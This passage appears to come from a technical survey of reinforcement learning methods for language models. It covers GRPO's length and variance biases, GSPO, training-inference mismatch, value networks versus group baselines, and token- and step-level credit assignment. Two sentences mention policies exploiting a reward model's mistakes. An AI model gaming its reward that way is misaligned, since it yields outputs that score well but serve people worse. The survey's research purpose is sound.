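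During DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, a version of R1 without supervised fine-tuning, responses kept getting longer, and many people took this as evidence that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues noticed that some of the growth could instead come from the averaging.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a second bias. If a model answers a question correctly in 8 of 16 attempts, the standard deviation is 0.5, and GRPO doubles the advantages. If it succeeds only once, the standard deviation is 0.24, and GRPO multiplies them by 4.1. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets wrong, but also to questions it almost always gets right, from which it has little left to learn.

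Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the response's length. In the example with rewards of 3, 1, 1 and −1, the advantages are 2, 0, 0 and −2. Dr. GRPO's advantage equals the leave-one-out advantage up to a constant factor.

To test the change, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer in both runs as the reward rose, so the bias was not the only cause. But after the reward began to level off, responses kept growing only with GRPO. On test questions, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same.

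The error predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divided the loss by the response's length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length, so the division affects them all equally.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) traces much of the lengthening to wrong answers. A model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer answers than one trained only on correct responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the bias tends to shorten responses when most answers are right and lengthen them when most are wrong. It considers the effect minor in GRPO because the contributions of good and bad responses roughly balance in each step. That is hard to reconcile with Liu's experiment, but the balance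 could well differ between models and sets of questions.

### One ratio for the whole response

Another weakness appears when training updates the policy several times on the same batch of responses. GRPO then weights each token by PPO's probability ratio to correct for how much the policy has changed since it generated the token.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argued that this correction doesn't work as intended. Such weighting relies on averaging over many samples from the same distribution, but training uses only one sampled token at each position in a response. The weights then mostly add noise, which builds up over long responses. The researchers, who develop the Qwen models at Alibaba, had seen training collapse as a result, and going back to an earlier version of the model and changing the settings often didn't help.

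Their alternative, GSPO, uses a single ratio for the response:

s = [ π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ]^(1/length)

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and a good score, and an update has raised the probability of one token by 30% and left the others unchanged. In GRPO, that token's ratio of 1.3 is above the limit of 1.27 that Zheng and colleagues used, so the token contributes no further gradient. In GSPO, s is 1.00026, which is within the much tighter limit of 1.0004, so all 1,000 tokens still contribute and are weighted equally. If the token had instead become ten times as likely, s would be 1.0023, and the entire response would contribute no gradient.

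In an experiment on mathematics and programming with a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSPO excluded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO. It still learned faster from the same number of questions and amount of computation.

This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. After a single update, about 10% of the experts used for the same response were different, so the probabilities of individual tokens could jump. GRPO had worked on this model only with *routing replay*, which records the experts used during generation and forces the updated policy to use them again when computing the ratios. This takes additional memory and communication. GSPO trained stably without it. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) attributes the stability to the averaging, which dampens the effect of a few extreme tokens.

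GSPO uses s both to weight responses and to clip them, which means ignoring those whose probability has changed too much. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment on the same kind of model that removed the weighting and kept the clipping. The learning curves with and without the weighting mostly overlapped, which suggests that most of GSPO's benefit comes from the clipping.

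GSPO does not remove the length bias, because each token's share of the gradient still depends on response length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* finds the bias more harmful in GSPO than in GRPO.

### Different probabilities from the same weights

The program that generates responses and the program that computes gradients can assign different probabilities to the same token, even before the first update. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in a different order and round them differently. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that at some positions the two programs give different tokens the highest probability.

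A policy gradient is correct only if the responses come from the policy being updated. Mixture-of-experts models violate this condition most severely, because a small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, and the error then spreads through the remaining layers.

The obvious correction is to weight each token by k = p/q, where p is its probability in the training program and q its probability in the generating program. This is right on average, but k becomes huge on the few tokens where the two probabilities differ sharply. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated an upper limit on the resulting error in the gradient. For a trained mixture-of-experts model, this limit was more than twenty times the limit with no correction.

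Most developers therefore cap k at a fixed value, or ignore tokens whose k falls outside a range. Yu and colleagues object that a fixed limit treats disagreements of the same size differently depending on the token's probability. Suppose a token's odds in the training program are three times its odds in the generating program. If p is 0.5, then q is 0.25 and k is 2. If p is 0.99, then q is 0.97 and k is only 1.02. A cap of 1.5 would reduce the first token's weight but not the second's.

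In their measurements, the size of the disagreement in odds hardly depended on the token's probability, so they capped the odds ratio at 3.3. This is equivalent to capping k at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), which is 2.15 for a token with p = 0.5 and 1.023 for one with p = 0.99.

They compared this with earlier remedies on three mixture-of-experts models, all trained on grade-school mathematics. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests, over three training runs.

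| Remedy | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact weighting by k | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Fixed cap on k | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Ignoring tokens with k outside a range | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| A more precise number format | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
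| Cap on the odds ratio | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The new cap scored highest on all three models, but it beat the next best remedy by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, about as much as results varied between runs. Simply ignoring the tokens that caused the problem did nearly as well on two of the models. Zheng and colleagues had expected GSPO to tolerate the mismatch because it uses only the probability of the whole response. The result for Qwen3 fits that expectation, but on the oldest model GSPO did no better than skipping reinforcement learning.

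The direction of the correction strongly affects accuracy. Tokens with k above 1 caused 99.96% of the variation in the weights. When Yu and colleagues also raised the weights of tokens with a very small k, accuracy on Qwen1.5-MoE fell to 6.0%.

### When a value network still helps

By 2026, papers had reported that several new methods with value networks did better than GRPO, mostly in comparisons at a single batch size. Wei and colleagues suspected that the batch size determined which method did better, and tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

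Their explanation is about the direction of the gradient. GRPO's advantages are right on average but noisy, and averaging over a larger batch removes the noise. A value network reduces the noise from the start, but its mistakes tilt the average gradient, and no amount of data corrects that. If B is the number of trajectories in each update, the expected agreement between the estimated gradient and the true one is about

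c / √(1 + ν/B)

where c is the agreement that an unlimited batch would reach, with 1 meaning exactly the right direction, and ν measures the noise. The following example uses invented values.

| Trajectories per update | PPO (c = 0.8, ν = 100) | GRPO (c = 1, ν = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

PPO is ahead with small batches, the two methods draw level at 433 trajectories, and GRPO is ahead after that.

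The researchers checked the formula on two standard simulations, a pendulum and a running robot called HalfCheetah. They changed both to give a single reward at the end of an episode, as a reward model gives a single reward for a whole response. The formula closely predicted the measured agreement at six batch sizes. The noise rose steeply with episode length. For HalfCheetah, ν was 144 for episodes of 5 actions and 4,032 for episodes of 200.

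GRPO therefore needed larger batches for longer episodes. On the pendulum, it needed 4 trajectories per update to overtake a PPO that relied heavily on its value network when episodes had 5 actions, 256 when they had 25, and 65,536 when they had 200. A PPO that relied only lightly on its value network was harder to beat, and GRPO never overtook it on HalfCheetah with episodes of 25 or 200 actions.

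Language models followed the same pattern:

- On mathematics, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16. With 1,024 or more, GRPO led or tied.
- In a harder task, an agent worked at a computer terminal for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.

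The value network can be worth the extra computation when data are scarce. On the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with a batch size of 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

These value networks took the reference answer and a worked solution as input on mathematics, and the hidden tests on terminal tasks. Such information would seldom be available with human preferences, since a request for a poem, for example, has no reference answer. The terminal results also come from a single training run for each setting.

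Ahmadian and colleagues saw no benefit from a value network in 2024, possibly because their models' answers were short. Their better policies wrote conversational answers of about 60 tokens, and the noise that a value network removes grows with the number of actions, which here are tokens.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether group baselines can replace a value network in ordinary control tasks. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites experiments in which they generally could not, because a group baseline doesn't show which actions in an episode mattered. But *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that a group baseline matched or beat PPO on a set of standard tasks. Wei and colleagues note that running more simulations in parallel favoured the group baseline in that work, which agrees with their own results on batch size.

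Other researchers are trying to reduce the computing resources the value network needs. Wei and colleagues list one design in which it shares most of its weights with the policy, and another in which it predicts a single value for the whole response, so that training needs only one response to each prompt.

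## 2024–2026: Credit for tokens, steps and turns

A value network is used to estimate how much each token contributed to the final score. A TAMER trainer supplied that information directly, by pressing a key within about half a second of each move. Nobody can rate each token this way for a language model, whose response gets a single score after hundreds or thousands of tokens. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether training needs to divide that score among the tokens and, if so, how.

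### One mistake in a short response

A shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens and sells 5. The policy is asked how many are left and writes "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 5 = 29." Although the multiplication is right, the subtraction is wrong, so the response scores 0 instead of the 1 given for a correct answer.

Suppose the policy multiplies correctly 90% of the time and then subtracts correctly 80% of the time, and that a wrong product always leads to a wrong answer. Its average score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When an answer is wrong and scores 0, a response-level method subtracts this average from the score and gives every token an advantage of −0.72. The true advantage of a step is the change it makes to the chance of success.

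| Text so far | Chance of success | True advantage of the last step | Response-level advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 72% | | |
| 3 × 12 = 36 | 80% | +0.08 | −0.72 |
| 36 − 5 = 29 | 0% | −0.80 | −0.72 |

The update from this response makes the correct multiplication less likely, but updates from successful responses that begin the same way make it more likely. Of all the responses that begin with the correct product, 80% succeed, which gives the multiplication an advantage of +0.28, and 20% fail, which gives it −0.72. The average is 0.8 × 0.28 − 0.2 × 0.72 = +0.08, the true advantage. But the individual values have a standard deviation of 0.4, five times that average. It takes about 25 such responses for the typical error of the average to fall to 0.08.

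### When the response score is enough

He, Xia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* that a response-level score gives the right gradient on average for responses of any length. They assume that each token earns a hidden reward and that the score is the sum of these rewards. They reject the usual assumption that only the last token earns a reward, because a reader can often grasp a response after the first 80% of its words.

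Suppose three tokens earn hidden rewards of 0.5, −1 and 0.8, so the response scores 0.3. A program with access to those rewards would credit each token with the rewards from that token on, because a token can't affect earlier rewards.

| Token | Hidden reward | Rewards from here on | Rewards already earned | Sum of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
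| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

Crediting each token with the full score includes rewards earned before that token was chosen. Those rewards don't depend on the choice, so, like a baseline, they leave the average gradient unchanged. The program therefore doesn't need to divide the score among the tokens.

He and colleagues apply this result to PPO, GRPO and the leave-one-out method, and conclude that developers can concentrate on the response score. If a program can detect wrong steps or bad formatting, developers can add its findings to that score. But if a reward model fails to detect a mistake in the middle of a response, the score is wrong, and so is the average gradient.

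The theorem also does not address noise in the gradients. He and colleagues themselves expect PPO to outperform GRPO if PPO's value network is good enough, because a baseline that changes along the response gives smoother gradients. So the dispute is mostly about how many responses training needs.

Methods that reward individual tokens also raise the question of whether their gains come from better credit or from extra information. *SCAR* (2025) cites experiments in which training on annotators' judgements of separate spans of text worked better than training on one overall reward. Such judgements improve credit by showing where a mistake is, and they may also add information by recording mistakes that an overall score misses.

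### Spreading one score over the response

A program can also divide an existing score among tokens without more human feedback. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this with the reward model's attention weights, the proportions in which the network combines information from different tokens. It uses the last layer's weights at the point where the reward model produces its score. If the score is 2 and three tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the tokens receive rewards of 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6. Every response keeps the same total, so the best policy stays the same. The reward model already computes these weights, so the method adds almost no computation.

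Chan and colleagues compared it with ordinary PPO and with PPO that spread the score evenly over the tokens. The table shows the average reward during training, which reflects both the speed of learning and the final result.

| Task and policy | Whole score at the last token | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Reddit summaries, GPT-J with 6 billion weights | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
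| Conversation, OpenLLaMA with 7 billion weights | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On the conversation task, an automatic judge preferred the attention method's answers to those of ordinary PPO 69% of the time. But spreading the reward evenly across tokens, which uses no information about which tokens mattered, produced most of the gain in reward on that task. The difference on summaries was within the margin of error.

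When Chan and colleagues required film reviews of 140 to 160 tokens instead of 20 to 30, ordinary PPO often found a good policy and then lost it, while training stayed stable with either way of spreading the score across tokens. Part of PPO's difficulty seems to be the distance between a token and the reward, since the value network has to carry the score back across the whole response. The researchers did not search for settings that might have stabilized ordinary PPO.

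All the shares have the same sign as the score, so a mistake in a response that scores well gets a positive reward. That reward may even be the largest, because the reward model may have given the mistake the most attention weight. *SCAR* calls attention weights a heuristic and uses *Shapley values* from game theory instead. A segment's Shapley value is the change in score when that segment is added, averaged over all the orders in which the segments could be added.

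Suppose a good segment alone scores 3, a faulty one alone scores −1, both together score 1, and an empty response scores 0. Adding the faulty segment first changes the score by −1, and adding it second changes it by −2, so its value is the average, −1.5. The good segment's value is 2.5, and the two values add up to the full response's score of 1. An exact calculation requires scoring every combination of segments, which soon becomes impractical because ten segments already have 1,024 combinations.

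### Reading credit from the policy's probabilities

DPO treats a response as a single action, but Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that it can also be understood one token at a time. Under a KL penalty, the best policy π* satisfies this equation for every token a that it could add to a text s:

β log( π*(a|s) / ρ(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Here ρ is the reference model, r is the token's hidden reward, s′ is the text with the token added, and V is the reward still to come under π*, minus future penalties. The right-hand side measures how much better the token is than expected. If β is 0.1 and training has cut a token's probability to a tenth of what the reference model gives it, the token's credit is 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.23.

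Summing the equation over the tokens in a response cancels every V except the prompt's. The prompt's V cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, as Z did in the original derivation, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss.

To check the token credits, the researchers trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on comparisons of Reddit summaries. They then introduced two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The log ratios changed mainly at the two errors, although people had only compared whole summaries. The researchers describe this evidence as qualitative.

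Comparisons of complete responses constrain only the sum of each response's token credits. How the network divides that sum among the tokens depends on how it generalizes from other examples. If the credits are accurate, searching for a more probable response should find a better one. Beam search does this by keeping several partial responses at each step and extending the most probable. Keeping five raised the policy's win rate against the summaries people had preferred by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse, as happens when a policy exploits a reward model.

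Xiao and colleagues found direct evidence that some parts of a response matter more than others. They cut 1,000 pairs of responses at various points and had language models finish them. Even with a short opening, completions of the preferred response scored higher than completions of the other, and the gap grew more slowly as the openings got longer.

In *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025) used the log ratios during online training. At each position, their method adds up a response's log ratios so far and subtracts the average of this sum over all the sampled responses that reach that position. It then multiplies the difference by β and adds it to GRPO's advantage. They report 12.9% higher accuracy than GRPO on reasoning tasks, and equal performance with 29% of the GPU time.

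The justification for the method is that any language model is optimal for some reward function. This is true, but that function need not resemble what people want. If the policy has started to favour a bad habit, its log ratios give the habit positive credit, which the outcome reward has to correct.

Brown and colleagues train token values directly. Their method, KL-regularised Q-learning, estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after adding token a to text s. It uses the same relationship between values and probabilities:

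Q(s, a) = β log( π(a|s) / ρ(a|s) ) + V(s)

An extra output on the policy network predicts V. The program generates responses, estimates each token's return much as PPO does, and adjusts the network to bring Q closer to that return. Suppose β is 0.1, V is 1.0 and the estimated return is 1.2. If V stayed fixed, Q would match the return when the log ratio was 2, which would make the token 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model. In practice, each update moves Q only part of the way toward the return and also changes V.

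Brown and colleagues proved that these updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO. With a 1-billion-weight Pythia model and settings chosen for PPO, the method earned about as much reward as PPO on Reddit summaries and conversation. GPT-4o mini rated the method's responses above PPO's at every strength of KL penalty, but the test used only 32 prompts per task. Predicting the value of later tokens seemed to help in early experiments, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues had obtained the best results without such predictions.

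### Groups of tokens as actions

Using fewer actions also brings them closer to the reward. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) groups tokens into *macro actions*, usually of five tokens each. The policy still writes one token at a time, but PPO gives each group one value prediction, one advantage and one probability ratio, which is the product of its tokens' ratios. A 50-token summary then has 10 actions. With λ = 0.95, the influence of a later prediction error halves about every 70 tokens instead of every 14.

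The researchers trained Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion weights and compared their responses to 50 prompts per task with those of models trained with ordinary PPO. The table shows how often each judge preferred the version with macro actions.

| Task and judge | 2 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, GPT-4 | 78% | 86% |
| Reddit summaries, people | 74% | 69% |
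| Conversation, GPT-4 | 58% | 72% |
| Conversation, people | 52% | 56% |

The human judgements don't show a clear improvement for conversation, where 56% is only 28 prompts out of 50, but they do for summaries. The smaller model also needed only about 1,700 updates to reach the reward that ordinary PPO reached after 3,700. In programming, where a compiler supplied the reward, the 7-billion-weight model solved 9.5% of problems on the first attempt, up from 7.0%.

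Groups of one token give ordinary PPO, and a single group gives the response-level view, which treats the whole response as one action. On summaries, the response-level version earned the highest score from the reward model, but GPT-4 judged that groups of five tokens gave the best balance of qualities. In conversation, groups of ten earned the highest score. Grouping tokens by grammatical phrase earned less reward than dividing the text every five tokens, so the benefit probably comes from having fewer actions, regardless of where the text is divided.

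### Restarting from a partial response

The most direct way to measure a step's contribution is to go back and see how often the policy succeeds with and without it. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, replaced PPO's value network with this procedure:

1. The policy writes a response, and the program divides it into steps.
2. From the text before and after each step, the policy writes nine new continuations.
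3. The average score of the continuations is the value of that text, and the change in value across a step is the advantage of all its tokens.

In the pen example, six of nine continuations from the prompt might be right, compared with seven of nine after the correct product and none after the wrong subtraction. The estimated advantages would then be +0.11 for the multiplication and −0.78 for the subtraction, close to the true +0.08 and −0.80. The continuations are used only to estimate values, and the policy does not train on them.

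A method from 2015 had used the same idea for control tasks, but it required an environment that can return to any earlier state. A physical robot can't do this, and even the standard software for Mountain Car lets a program reset only to the start of an episode. In text, the state is the text itself, so a program can restore it by feeding the partial response back into the model, and the only extra computation is generating the continuations.

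Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models on grade-school and competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. They tuned PPO extensively and changed only how it estimated advantages. The restarting method reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the leave-one-out method. With the 1.1-billion-weight model, it matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the updates and a third of the time, although each update took up to five times as long. With the 7-billion-weight model, it needed about a third of the updates and two-thirds of the time.

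They also tested why PPO did worse. They estimated the value of each partial solution from 256 continuations and checked PPO's value network against these estimates. Given five possible next steps, the network picked the best one hardly more often than chance for most of training. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, where the text was less like its training data. By the usual measure the network was well trained, explaining 70% to 90% of the variation in returns, but it may have learned which problems were hard without learning which steps were good.

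PPO's finer credit was often wrong, which helps explain why methods that give every token the same advantage can match it. The value networks that later helped Wei and colleagues at small batch sizes received the reference answer, which made it easier to assign credit accurately.

All these results come from problems with checkable answers. If the reward came from human preferences instead, a reward model would have to score every continuation, and more precise credit would also help the policy exploit that model's mistakes.

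### When somebody replies

In a conversation, the next state depends on what the user writes, and when an agent uses tools, it depends on a program's output. The transitions are therefore unknown to the agent again, as they were in Mountain Car. A developer can sometimes restore a program's files and run it again, but can't make a person forget one message before trying another version.

Unknown replies also break the cancellation that DPO relies on. The equation for the best policy now contains the average of V over possible replies, but the conversation continues from V after the actual reply. The difference between the two is due to chance and doesn't cancel out of the sum.

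Suppose a chatbot asks for more detail. The expected final score is 0.8 if the user gives a useful answer and 0.4 if not. Half of all users give a useful answer, so the expected score before the user replies is 0.6, and the reply raises or lowers it by 0.2. If people compare two whole conversations and prefer the one with the more helpful user, DPO credits the chatbot's words for the difference.

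Bai's crowdworkers avoided this problem by comparing two responses at the same point in a conversation, but this meant they had to judge a question or a suggestion before seeing where it led, as a TAMER trainer did. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues suggest extending DPO to branching conversations. *Q-SFT* (2024) adapts Q-learning to dialogue and other multi-turn tasks. It learns values through supervised fine-tuning because the usual approach adds new output layers that have no pretraining.

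Tasks are easier to study when a program can check success. In ALFWorld, a text game, an agent has up to 50 moves to do a household job such as finding an object and putting it somewhere else. The GiGPO algorithm finds points where several attempts at the same job reached the same situation. If two attempts reached a closed fridge and only the one that opened it succeeded, opening the fridge gets credit.

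*RLiD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists published ALFWorld results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, all after 150 rounds of training. GiGPO succeeded in 86.7% of games, GRPO in 72.8% and PPO in 54.4%. Crediting single turns, as GiGPO does, evidently helps in this game. GiGPO works because different attempts often pass through the same rooms, as they do through the cells of a grid, whereas two open-ended conversations seldom reach the same point.

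### Scoring actions instead of tokens

Chen and colleagues go further and remove text generation from the decision. A program gives the model a description of the situation, a short memory of earlier events and a menu of possible actions, each labelled with a letter or digit. The model reads this once and assigns a probability to each label. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities without the model writing any text during training.

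The argument for doing so is about noise. An agent can write "The apple is probably in the fridge, so I'll go there" or just "go to fridge", and the game responds in the same way. Ordinary training gives all the words credit for the move. Chen and colleagues split the gradient into two parts:

∇ log P(text) = ∇ log P(action) + ∇ log P(wording, given the action)

If the reward depends only on the action, the second part averages to zero and only adds noise. This doesn't prove that a menu is better, because writing out reasons also gives a model more computation to use in choosing.

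The main result is for ALFWorld, where the full method succeeded in 99.3% of unfamiliar games after 12.7 GPU-hours. Training the same language model on tokens reached 86.6% after 17.3 GPU-hours. The full method first trains a newer model to choose from menus, then trains the 1.5-billion-weight model to imitate the newer model's successful games. When the smaller model learned from menus by reinforcement learning alone, it reached 80% to 86% after 11 to 14 GPU-hours. Most of the full method's 13-point lead over token training therefore seems to come from imitating a better player. DARS, a token-level method with longer training, had reached 96.9%.

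Tests on other tasks separate the two kinds of training more cleanly:

- On multiple-choice science questions, the menu method scored 78.6% against 75.9% for GRPO with a short written rationale, at about a tenth of the cost. With a newer model that reasoned better in writing, GRPO led by 85.8% to 84.0%.
- In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the menu method solved 44.5% of levels and the best token-level version 16.3%. The menu method needed a correction that stopped the model from favouring particular labels. Without it, the model settled on one label and solved 5.9%.
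- In an arithmetic game, the menu method scored 44.4% and training on written answers 32.0%. Without the label correction, the menu method scored 33.1%.

The method also needs a list of possible actions. A game can provide one, but a request for a poem can't.

To measure the noise exactly, Chen and colleagues used FrozenLake, a gridworld in which an agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid of ice and sometimes slips. Dynamic programming can calculate the true advantage of every move there. At the start of training, wording accounted for 71% of the variation in the log-probability gradients when the model wrote only its answer. When the model also wrote a rationale of up to 30 words, the share was 97%, although most of those outputs contained no valid move.

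Choosing from a menu removes this noise but leaves the problem of deciding which moves deserve credit. With exact advantages, the gradient from 128 episodes had a cosine of 0.88 with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction. With GRPO's advantages, the cosine was 0.54. On moves that changed the chance of success by more than two percentage points, GRPO's advantage had the right sign only 52% of the time. About 46% of all moves received no credit because the attempts in their group had all succeeded or all failed. GRPO's updates still achieved 58% of the improvement that exact advantages gave.
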